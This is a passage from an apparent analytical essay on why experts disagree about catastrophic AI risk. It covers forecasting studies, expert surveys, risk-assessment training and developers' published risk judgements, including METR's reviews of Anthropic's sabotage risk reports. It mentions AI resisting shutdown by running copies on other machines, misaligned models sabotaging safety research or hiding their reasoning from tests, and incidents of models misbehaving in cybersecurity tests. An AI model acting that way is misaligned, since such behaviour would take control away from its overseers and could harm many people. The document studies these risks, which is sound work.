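Some apparent disagreement about evidence may come from people reading the questions differently. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI system will resist being shut down. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine a trivial incident that only technically counts. If the first person then gives a much higher risk of catastrophe, the two are judging different events.

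The METR question had a similar problem. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the web forum LessWrong asked what evading shutdown involved. An AI might only need copies of itself on other machines that start a replacement when someone switches one off, or it might need to break into secure private computing clusters. The reader thought breaking in would take a team of human engineers.

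Participants answered this question twice, once in about ten minutes and once in about an hour, with slightly different wording. The concerned group's median probability was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the longer one, while the sceptics' was 1% both times. The extra time and discussion before the second answer make this an imperfect test of whether people repeat their estimates. But the concerned group's 15-point drop is large compared with the 1.2 points by which the question was expected to narrow the gap.

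The instructions for judging risk after an event could also be read in two ways. A participant estimating the risk if the US government passes strict rules on AI could consider only what the rules would do and lower her estimate, or she could also consider what must have happened to make the government pass them and raise it. Most participants seem to have answered in the second way, so their answers don't show whether they thought the rules themselves would help.

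Even the carefully defined outcome left out much of what some people fear. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 summary, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk he expected from AI. In the typical takeover he pictures, the economy grows rapidly and the AI systems keep some humans alive, but humanity permanently loses control of its future. Someone with his view who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 40% would therefore answer about 10% in this study.

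Josh Rosenberg replied that the organisers had wanted a definition closer to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but couldn't find a satisfactory way to judge whether that had happened. Their advisers who were concerned about AI risk had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of it. Greenblatt's objection suggests that better wording might widen the gap between the two groups, because including takeovers could raise the concerned group's estimates by more than the sceptics'.

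### Agreeing on the arguments but not their weight

At the end of the project, the participants listed the best arguments on each side. The organisers concluded that both groups understood their opponents well. The concerned group correctly reported that sceptics distrust theoretical arguments without real examples and think it is hard to kill everyone. The sceptics knew that the concerned group sees rapid progress in AI and commercial pressure on developers to be careless.

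In the discussion of the summary, Alex Lawsen, a participant, pointed out an important omission. The concerned group had argued that survival requires many things to go right, but the sceptics left this out of their account of the concerned group's views. The concerned group did report the sceptics' version, in which extinction requires many things to go wrong. Soares and Carlsmith had the same disagreement. The survey asked for only three arguments a side, so the omission may just reflect which ones people chose to mention. But if the sceptics had missed the point, showing them a longer list of things that must go wrong would not have helped.

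Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the dispute to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Each side can accept the other's facts and still disagree about which part of history is the right comparison for AI. Anyone writing down a threat model would have to choose between these comparisons to set its baseline.

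The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Ted Sanders, one of the two subject experts among the sceptics, suggested that this might come from the positions they were defending. Sceptics can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, whereas people predicting something unprecedented have to explain how it would happen. David Mathers, another commenter, doubted that the study had found a general difference in outlook, because nobody had checked whether the concerned group trusted such arguments on other subjects. The organisers list that as a question for further research.

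### Experts who don't know the vocabulary

Another explanation is that many experts are unfamiliar with the ideas behind the threat models. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this by surveying 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About 10% of the people Field emailed replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

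Field asked experts how well they knew several terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful things, such as survival and resources. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. (The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which is too low.) For scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% had at most heard the name. The experts also had gaps in their own field, since 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a statistical tool from machine learning courses.

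The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might be impossible to control. They tended to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself and to want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

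People who knew the safety terms leaned towards the second view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI system, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may therefore come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

He calls the link strong in his conclusion, but the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was a modest −0.23. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so familiarity statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

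Even that 5% may not be an effect of learning the concept. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and a few work on it professionally. The safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, were much less likely than the others to call the risks overstated, averaging 1.6 on a five-point scale against 3.3 for academics. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, with a typical spread of 1.3 points across the sample, their presence alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18 between familiarity and calling the risks overstated. This would happen even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's beliefs.

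A better test is to teach some people the ideas and see whether their views change. Field did something like this, giving each respondent one of four short readings at random. Three warned about AI or other dangerous technologies, including a piece on alignment by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a news article that mentioned neither advanced AI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The readings also took only a few minutes, which is hardly enough time to learn a subject.

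People can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the phrase means.

Respondents may also have understood the word "catastrophic" differently. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two answers are consistent, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but some people may have had a different kind of catastrophe in mind for each. One respondent complained that the public debate focuses on rogue AI and neglects slow damage to society, such as rising inequality and the loss of a common view of the world.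 Someone with that view could call the risk of AI takeover overstated and still be very worried about AI.

### Disagreement among the worried

People who use the same terms and share a concern about AI risk can still have different threats in mind. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, asking which scenarios they found most likely. Seventy-five replied, a response rate of 56%, much higher than Field's 10%.

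The researchers warned that the scenarios in their survey might overlap, and told readers to treat the results only as signposts. Overlap matters when respondents divide their probability among written categories. If an AI system helped to start a war and then seized power during it, one expert might count that as a war and another as an AI takeover. The two experts would then give different probabilities for both categories while expecting the same events.

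One category was also broader than some readers expected, because it included catastrophes from using AI too little as well as too much. A commenter called this a bad conflation. The reply was that humanity could have avoided both kinds of disaster by making different decisions about AI, though the survey's instructions should have made this clear. Two researchers could therefore have given this category the same probability while recommending opposite policies.

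### Forecasts that have come due

If the camps disagreed mainly about how fast AI is advancing, the last few years should have started to settle the dispute. By mid-2025, 38 of the Persuasion Tournament's short-term questions had answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. For instance, experts had expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

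Equal accuracy gives neither side much reason to defer to the other. Rapid progress does not necessarily support the concerned group either, even though sceptics often argue that 2100 is too soon for AI to threaten humanity. In the later project, both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic can therefore accept that AI is improving faster than she predicted and still expect it to take centuries to replace humans in that role.

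Most of that project's cruxes will not be resolved until 2030. The answers should help show which camp forecasts AI better over several years, but it will still be unclear how far to trust that camp's forecasts for 2100.

### How much of the gap each explanation covers

The organisers also asked about broader outcomes and longer periods, which gives a rough idea of how much the answers depend on the definition. The table shows the medians.

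| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final estimates | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

Changing the outcome from existential catastrophe to the deaths of most people cuts the ratio between the two sides' estimates by about four fifths, but widens the gap in percentage points by half. Whether the strict definition explains much of the disagreement therefore depends on which measure is used. The ratio is more useful for comparing how surprised each side would be by the outcome, while the gap in percentage points is more useful for comparing expected deaths.

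The two groups agree much more closely in the last row, on either scale. Its outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the population, and lasting misery caused by AI. Because the question both extended the period and broadened the outcome, we can't tell how much each change contributed. Timing clearly mattered, since the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100 and the sceptics spread it more evenly over the thousand years. This disagreement over timing is about facts, but nobody now alive will see most of the evidence.

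No single short-term question explained more than a small part of the gap, and Field's correlation implies that familiarity with a concept explains only about 5% of the variation in views. These figures can't be added, because the first is an expected change in a gap between forecasts and the second is a share of the variation in survey answers. Rosenberg and colleagues give good reasons to think that general outlook accounts for some of the rest, but they didn't measure how much.

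Dividing disagreements into those over concepts and those over evidence may also be too crude. *Why They Disagree* sorts the premises of arguments about AI into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The claim that any sufficiently capable AI system will try to preserve itself is a causal premise, so better definitions won't settle it. But researchers can test it only on existing systems, and the two camps disagree about how much we can learn about later systems from today's.

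Some of the sceptics thought the gap mattered less than its size suggests. One said a 1% risk was high. Another argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

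## Whether written models make risk assessment teachable

A newcomer can learn to talk about baselines, uplift and conditional probabilities in an afternoon without getting any better at judging a new threat. If written models make risk assessment teachable, people trained on one should agree more closely with experienced assessors about unfamiliar cases than similar untrained people do. The claim fails if they do no better, or if they improve only on cases like those they practised on.

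Experienced assessors are an awkward standard, though, because they often disagree. The two panels in SaferAI's pilot ended up 34 points apart on the hardest puzzle, so a newcomer who matched one would have been far from the other. Cases with known answers are a better standard where they exist.

SaferAI, AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute recruited people for what they already knew. They didn't train newcomers and test them on new cases, so their studies provide no direct evidence about whether written models make risk assessment teachable. The evidence below is drawn by analogy from geopolitical forecasting, software security and intelligence analysis.

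### An hour of forecasting training

The Good Judgment Project was a team of researchers who competed in forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Each year the team randomly assigned volunteers to receive either up to an hour of training or none, then had them forecast events such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up a forecast's squared errors across the possible outcomes, so lower is better. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, while someone who gives it 50% scores 0.5. The last column of the table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, which measure how much individual forecasters differ from one another.

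| Tournament | Trained | Untrained | Improvement in Brier score | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability training | 119 | 152 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2011–12, scenario training | 113 | 152 | 11% | 0.5 |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% | 0.3 |

These are useful gains for an hour's work, but the two groups still overlap a lot. A trained forecaster picked at random would beat an untrained one about 58% of the time if the difference is 0.3 standard deviations, and about 66% of the time if it is 0.6.

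The first year's scenario training came closest to teaching a threat model. It taught people to question their assumptions, identify the main causes and consider the best and worst cases. The probability training, which covered base rates (how often similar events have happened), averaging and common biases, worked about as well.

Later versions combined the two and added a module on politics, including who holds power and how international institutions work. In the final year, trained forecasters ticked which principles they had used for each forecast. Those who cited base rates tended to be more accurate, but citing the political principles was not linked to accuracy. This is only a correlation, and better forecasters may simply be more likely to think of base rates. The result is still slightly discouraging for threat models, because they mostly teach the details of one subject and AI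 catastrophes have no base rate to look up.

The forecasters could also see their scores as events were decided, whereas nobody who estimates the chance of an AI takeover gets such feedback. The experiment tested only half of the claim about teachability, because it compared trained people with untrained ones but not with experienced professionals.

### Students with a checklist of threats

STRIDE, a method developed at Microsoft, is closer to the written models used for AI risk. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of threat to a software system: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through the system, looks up which kinds of threat apply to each part, and works through a checklist for each kind.

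For *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen taught STRIDE to 57 master's students over three years. The students had three lectures and a lab session, which is more training than most practitioners at Microsoft get. They then worked in teams to analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers. In the first two years, 81% of the threats an average team reported were correct, but the team found only 36% of the threats it should have found. In the third year, with a more complicated version of the system, the figures were 76% and 31%.

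Results varied widely around the averages, even though all the teams had the same lectures and checklist. One team found 53 threats, missed 2 and reported 15 incorrect ones, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

Scandariato and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, so the 36% could reflect a great improvement or none. They also had no group of professionals. They counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in STRIDE's own checklist, so a student who noticed a real danger missing from the checklist would have got no credit. The study therefore measures how well students apply a written model rather than how well they assess risk.

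There is a little evidence that STRIDE improved the students' thinking. In the third year, four teams wrote security requirements both before and after using it. Beforehand, all four neglected how the system would check users' identities, although their instructions told them to address it. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. But by then they had also spent much longer thinking about the system, and that alone might explain the improvement.

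Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, compared two ways of working through the diagram, one part at a time or one interaction at a time. The differences in the 45 students' correctness and speed were too small to be statistically significant, though the experiment couldn't show that the two versions were equivalent. If anything, the students did slightly better with the interaction version, which has a reputation for suiting experts. An earlier experiment found that the choice of version affected how many threats students missed, so the layout of a written method may matter for teaching even when its content hardly changes.

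Evidence on professionals is harder to compare. Mbaka and Tuma mention a study in which 25 practitioners learned a threat analysis method adapted from military strategy and produced very accurate results. Since both the people and the method were different, the practitioners' accuracy doesn't show whether STRIDE could bring a student up to a professional's level.

### Intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have taught written methods of reasoning for decades. In the United States, a 2004 law required such methods after the intelligence failures before the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), designed to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their first idea. Analysts using it list the possible explanations, mark which evidence is inconsistent with each, and favour the explanation with the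 least evidence against it.

The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) appears in official American and British handbooks, but few experiments have tested it, so its popularity is weak evidence that it works. One known flaw is that its answers can depart from probability theory when some explanations are much likelier than others to begin with (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019, *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*).

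For example, suppose criminals carry out 95% of break-ins at power companies and foreign states carry out 5%. Investigators of one break-in find a hacking tool that turns up in 60% of state attacks and 20% of criminal ones. The tool fits a state attack better, so an analyst who looks only at fit will blame a state. But among 1,000 break-ins, criminals would use the tool in 190 and states in only 30, so criminals are responsible for 86% of the break-ins where it turns up. If a class of analysts all learned to judge by fit, they would agree with one another in cases like this and usually be wrong.

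Training may do less for analysts than their employers hope. Dhami and Careless (2021) report that earlier research found intelligence analysts' performance was unrelated to their training or experience. If experience doesn't improve performance, a newcomer who learns to match experienced analysts hasn't necessarily learned anything useful.

*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. The study tested 56 analysts in one European country who assess national risks such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents, along with 116 master's students. Both groups answered puzzles that measure confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. They then had a 40-minute session, with a lecture and an exercise based on the *Challenger* launch, and answered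 a second set of puzzles.

The analysts started out less biased than the students, and both groups improved by a similar amount. By psychologists' usual standards, the improvement was between medium and large (a partial η² of 0.11). But there was no untrained control group, so some of the gain may have come from having done similar puzzles an hour earlier. The puzzles also measured bias, not the accuracy of risk estimates. Like the STRIDE students, the participants were poor judges of their own performance. Most thought they were less biased than other people, but their views of their own bias were unrelated to their scores.

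### Knowledge missing from the written brief

If experts rely on knowledge that isn't in the written model, a newcomer who has only the model will lack it. Lorenz and Fritz ran a relevant test with their simulated experts. They took published scores of AI agents (language models equipped with tools) on three sets of hacking tasks, hid one agent's score, and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. They repeated this for every agent, sometimes concealing the agents' names, the task set's name and description, or both.

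The table gives the correlation between the estimates and the true scores, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relation.

| Task set | Everything anonymous | Everything named |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |

A panel that knows nothing could produce the negative figures by guessing the average of the scores it can see. When the hidden score is high, the remaining scores have a lower average, so the panel guesses lower when it should guess higher.

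Naming the agents produced most of the improvement, while describing the tasks without naming the agents made hardly any difference. When the simulated experts could see the names, they reasoned that one agent was probably weaker than a certain newer model but stronger than a certain smaller one, whereas without the names they looked for patterns in the numbers. Much of the information behind such comparisons presumably came from their training data. But they had not simply memorised the scores. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench scores without giving any other information, the average errors were about three to four times as large.

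Some of the improvement may have come from the brief. With full information, the panel also received a short description of each agent, and a few of these contained hints, such as a mention of Claude 4 Opus's "higher success rate". Giving the panel names without descriptions would test background knowledge more cleanly.

The result applies only loosely to people, because a language model has read far more about AI systems than most security experts have, and estimating a missing score in a table is much easier than estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The missing knowledge also wasn't tacit in Polanyi's sense, since anyone could have written down which agents were newer or more capable. This is fairly encouraging for teaching, because a newcomer who does badly with a written model may lack ordinary facts, which a teacher could supply, rather than an expert's intuition.

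A course on a threat model would also have to explain the main terms of AI safety, since many of the machine-learning experts in Field's survey barely knew them. Examiners would need to be careful not to mistake fluency in these terms for good judgement about risk.

### Agreement as a side effect of teaching

Training everyone on one model could make individuals more accurate and still make the group less accurate. Suppose ten untrained assessors each have a typical error of 20 percentage points, and their errors are independent. Averaging their estimates reduces the typical error to 20 ÷ √10, or about 6 points. Training then cuts each person's error to 15 points, but because they have all learned the same model, their errors now have a correlation of 0.5. The typical error of their average is:

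15 × √((1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10) ≈ 11 points

Each assessor's error has fallen by a quarter, but the panel's error has nearly doubled. With these figures, the panel gets worse whenever the correlation between assessors' errors is above about 0.09. The comparison slightly overstates the harm from training, since untrained assessors who read the same newspapers will also share some errors.

The STRIDE teams show how a checklist might steer people in the same direction. They found far more cases of tampering, information disclosure and denial of service than of the other three kinds of threat. The first three apply to more parts of the diagram and have longer checklists. These counts may accurately reflect where the dangers are, but if the checklist were badly balanced, it would probably have skewed every team's results in the same way.

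There is little direct evidence that agreement drives out a correct independent view. In the clearest example, a simulated expert that had understood the ransom question gave way to four that hadn't, but its counterpart on another panel held firm. The forecasting training probably carries less of this risk because it taught people general principles for approaching a question rather than a list of threats to look for. Teachers of threat models could reduce the risk by having students write down the ways they think the harm could happen before seeing the model, or by teaching two conflicting models.

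### A trial of teachability

A proper trial would randomly assign newcomers to different kinds of training, give them all the same number of hours, and then test everyone on the same new cases. Dhami and colleagues used random assignment in their experiment on ACH with 50 working intelligence analysts, so it is feasible even with busy professionals. Using SaferAI's ransomware model as the example, the groups could be:

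| Group | Materials | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Written model | The ransomware model with its recorded reasons, plus practice cases | To test the claim |
| Facts only | The same facts about criminals, defences and AI systems in ordinary prose, plus the same practice cases | To separate the model's effect from that of background knowledge |
| General forecasting | The same facts and practice cases, plus training in base rates and common biases | To see whether a threat model adds anything to cheaper training |
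| Experienced assessors | No training | To provide the standard for comparison |

If training on the model beats the facts alone by 0.3 standard deviations, as in the weaker years of the forecasting experiment, the organisers would need about 175 people in each newcomer group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 45 in each group if the difference were 0.6.

The test cases should cover different attacks from the one used in training, such as AI-assisted fraud or an attack on a water company. Lehner and Adelman, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, criticise most research on that bias for having people reason from just a few items of evidence, so each case should include many. Some of the evidence should be doubtful. Tests of ACH treated all their evidence as perfectly accurate until Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments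 from uncertain evidence*, varied the reliability of the sources. At least one case should include a route to the harm that the ransomware model leaves out, to test whether training on the model makes people more likely to miss it.

The main outcome should be accuracy on questions whose answers the organisers know and the participants don't, such as how much an AI system helped novices with a hacking task in an unpublished experiment. For questions without known answers, the organisers could measure how far each newcomer's answers are from those of the experienced assessors, and report how much those assessors disagree. Graders should also assess the routes to harm that participants list, after an editor has put the lists into plain language so that nobody gains marks for using the written model's terms. A second test six months later would show whether any effect of the training lasts.

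The claim would fail if the group with the written model did no better on the new cases than the group with the facts alone. The organisers should also average each group's estimates and compare the averages with the known answers. If training on the model made individuals more accurate but their average less accurate, it would still help an organisation with one risk analyst, but a regulator that relies on a panel would do better to train its members in different ways.

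## Whether outsiders can repeat developers' risk judgements

Before an AI company releases a model, its staff judge how dangerous it is and publish their conclusion in a few words, such as "low risk" or "threshold not crossed". An outsider trying to repeat that judgement is in a similar position to a newcomer learning a threat model, except that the company also withholds some of the evidence.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a process that starts from written threat models. The threat model for misalignment concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. Staff test whether each new model's capabilities cross thresholds set in advance, consider how far safeguards reduce the danger, and reach an overall judgement. According to the commentator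 thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, one team runs the evaluations, a second criticises them, the findings go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decides.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, less often, a Risk Report covering all its models. Together, these documents show outsiders part of each step in the company's risk judgements.

| Step | What Anthropic publishes | What an outsider lacks |
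|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The routes to harm, with claims about each | The passages Anthropic has removed |
| Capability tests | Scores and summaries | Much of the underlying data |
| Safeguards | A description of each | A way to check that they are running |
| Decision | The conclusion and the main reasons | The discussion, and the weight each person gave to the evidence |

Someone could check every step of a developer's published reasoning and still miss a safeguard that isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations.

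Some threshold judgements matter less because the developer acts as if the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but it applies the stricter protections anyway. Two assessors who disagreed about the model's ability could both accept that decision. Their disagreement would matter more at the next threshold, for help with novel weapons, which Anthropic says Opus 5 has not crossed.

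### "Low" risk from Claude Opus 5.5

In July 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Opus 5 as "very low". In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the newer model had the best scores of any model so far on the company's main alignment test. Someone who compared only the two risk ratings might still conclude that it was more dangerous than Opus 5.

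The rating had changed in between, in the August Risk Report. Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. As with the single probabilities that Lohn criticises, readers can't tell from a one-word rating whether the developer has become less certain or has found stronger evidence of danger.

The ratings in both cards came from earlier judgements. Anthropic had already rated another model, Fable 5, as very low risk. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new alignment problems, so it gave it the same rating. This saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the first judgement carries over to every later rating based on it. Three weeks after the Opus 5 card came out, Anthropic raised its general rating to "low".

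Even the people who write these documents can confuse "low" risk with "very low" risk. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of an earlier system card from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Two months later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported a difference between the same two labels as a rise in risk.

The argument behind the rating is unusually explicit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims cover experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in the report, and the results of alignment tests. Anthropic rates such misalignment as "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on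 the other two.

None of the four grounds is enough by itself to support "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on their being at least partly independent. If a subtle flaw could have escaped notice in earlier models, it could also escape the tests on new ones, and those two grounds together would provide less support than they seem to. An outsider can raise this objection without seeing any secret data.

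Turning the argument into a number is harder, because readers must first agree on the range of probabilities that a word like "unlikely" covers. A simplified route to catastrophe has three conditions: the model has this hidden misalignment ("very unlikely"), it has strong abilities to act covertly ("unlikely"), and safeguards fail to prevent the harm (Anthropic thinks they are "somewhat likely" to succeed). One reader might put these conditions at 1%, 10% and 30%, which multiply to 0.03%. Another might put them at 5%, 25% and 45%, which multiply to 0.56%. Both readings are reasonable, but the totals differ by a factor of 19.

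Another of the eight claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Outsiders are well placed to challenge it, since they need only find a plausible route to harm that Anthropic has missed. The August report also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, evaluates the assessment. This is a weak check, for the reason Jackson and colleagues gave in warning about language models judging systems of their own kind.

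The table separates what outsiders could check about Opus 5.5 from what they would have to take on trust.

| Anthropic's judgement | What an outsider could check | What rests on internal judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 may help make known chemical or biological weapons, but can't replace the experts needed for novel ones | Scores on tests that are publicly available | Which weaknesses are serious enough to rule out the higher threshold |
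| AI has not brought about a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's development work | Very little, because the measures are internal | How much of any speed-up is due to AI |
| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | Whether the written argument holds together | The likelihood of each claim, and what counts as "low" |

In the middle row, the answer can depend on a judgement even when the data are good. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's output per researcher has risen 2.4-fold. If better computers and more experienced staff account for a 1.3-fold rise, AI accounts for a rise of about 1.8-fold (2.4 ÷ 1.3), which is below the threshold of 2. If they account for only a 1.1-fold rise, AI accounts for about 2.2-fold, which is above it.

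Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence that moved the general rating to "low". Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions about the incidents that the company had not fully answered, including which models and periods the runs covered and whether it could now confirm that there were no other incidents. Without those answers, outsiders can't work out how often such incidents happen.

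### "Critical" capability in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The label refers to what the model could do without safeguards, whereas Anthropic's "low" refers to the chance of catastrophe with safeguards in place. The same model could therefore be both Critical and low-risk if its safeguards worked well enough.

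In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI can support its designation of Astra with examples, and an outsider could go a long way towards confirming it with one well-documented success by the model. Showing that a model is below Critical is much harder, because a failed test may only mean that the testers didn't get the best out of it. Anthropic faces the same difficulty when it calls a risk low, since it first has to rule out many routes to harm.

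To repeat OpenAI's judgement, outsiders would need a version of Astra with its safeguards switched off, realistic targets they are allowed to attack, and records of how much people helped. Two assessors with identical results could still disagree about whether four systems count as "many". OpenAI also makes the decision internally. Under the 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

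Outsiders have less reason to distrust a company that announces a danger than one that rules it out, because announcing a danger usually brings restrictions and bad publicity. But they still have some reason for doubt, since a company may also gain from advertising how powerful its model is.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer with access to confidential material can check much more than the public can. The fullest example concerns *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They considered nine ways a misaligned model might contribute to a later catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or distorting decisions in a major government. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

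Evan Hubinger was one of the report's two internal reviewers. He later estimated the chance of human extinction at more than 10%, which is compatible with this conclusion because the report covered only particular models as they stood in summer 2025.

Anthropic also asked METR, the testing organisation, for an external review. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw the full text of the report and of the internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier threshold decision. They also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions their assessment depended on and asked it to confirm each one.

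This list revealed a mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on how the models wrote out their reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A member of the public could not have discovered this, and Anthropic might not have either if METR had not asked.

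METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions on all nine routes, but only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims behind them. One claim was that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought some misaligned behaviour might not need complex reasoning, so the alignment tests could miss it. The other claim, that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, relied heavily on those tests.

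METR doubted two claims but still judged the risk to be low because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models gave little cause for alarm. As models become more capable, developers can rely less on limited abilities as evidence of low risk and have to rely more on the kinds of claim that METR doubted.

METR also wanted Anthropic to say which pieces of evidence were critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if they were wrong. In a quantitative risk model, a reader can find this out by changing one input at a time, as with the ransomware model. Bowman and colleagues made their argument in prose, so the reviewers had to ask.

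Even with confidential access, METR interviewed only one employee to check Anthropic's answers, and couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computation had gone into newer models. METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement that gave Anthropic the right to review the text before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and METR says the process did not affect its conclusions.

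In the later reviews, the arguments supported the conclusions less well. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

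In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that models automating research and development posed very little catastrophic risk. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

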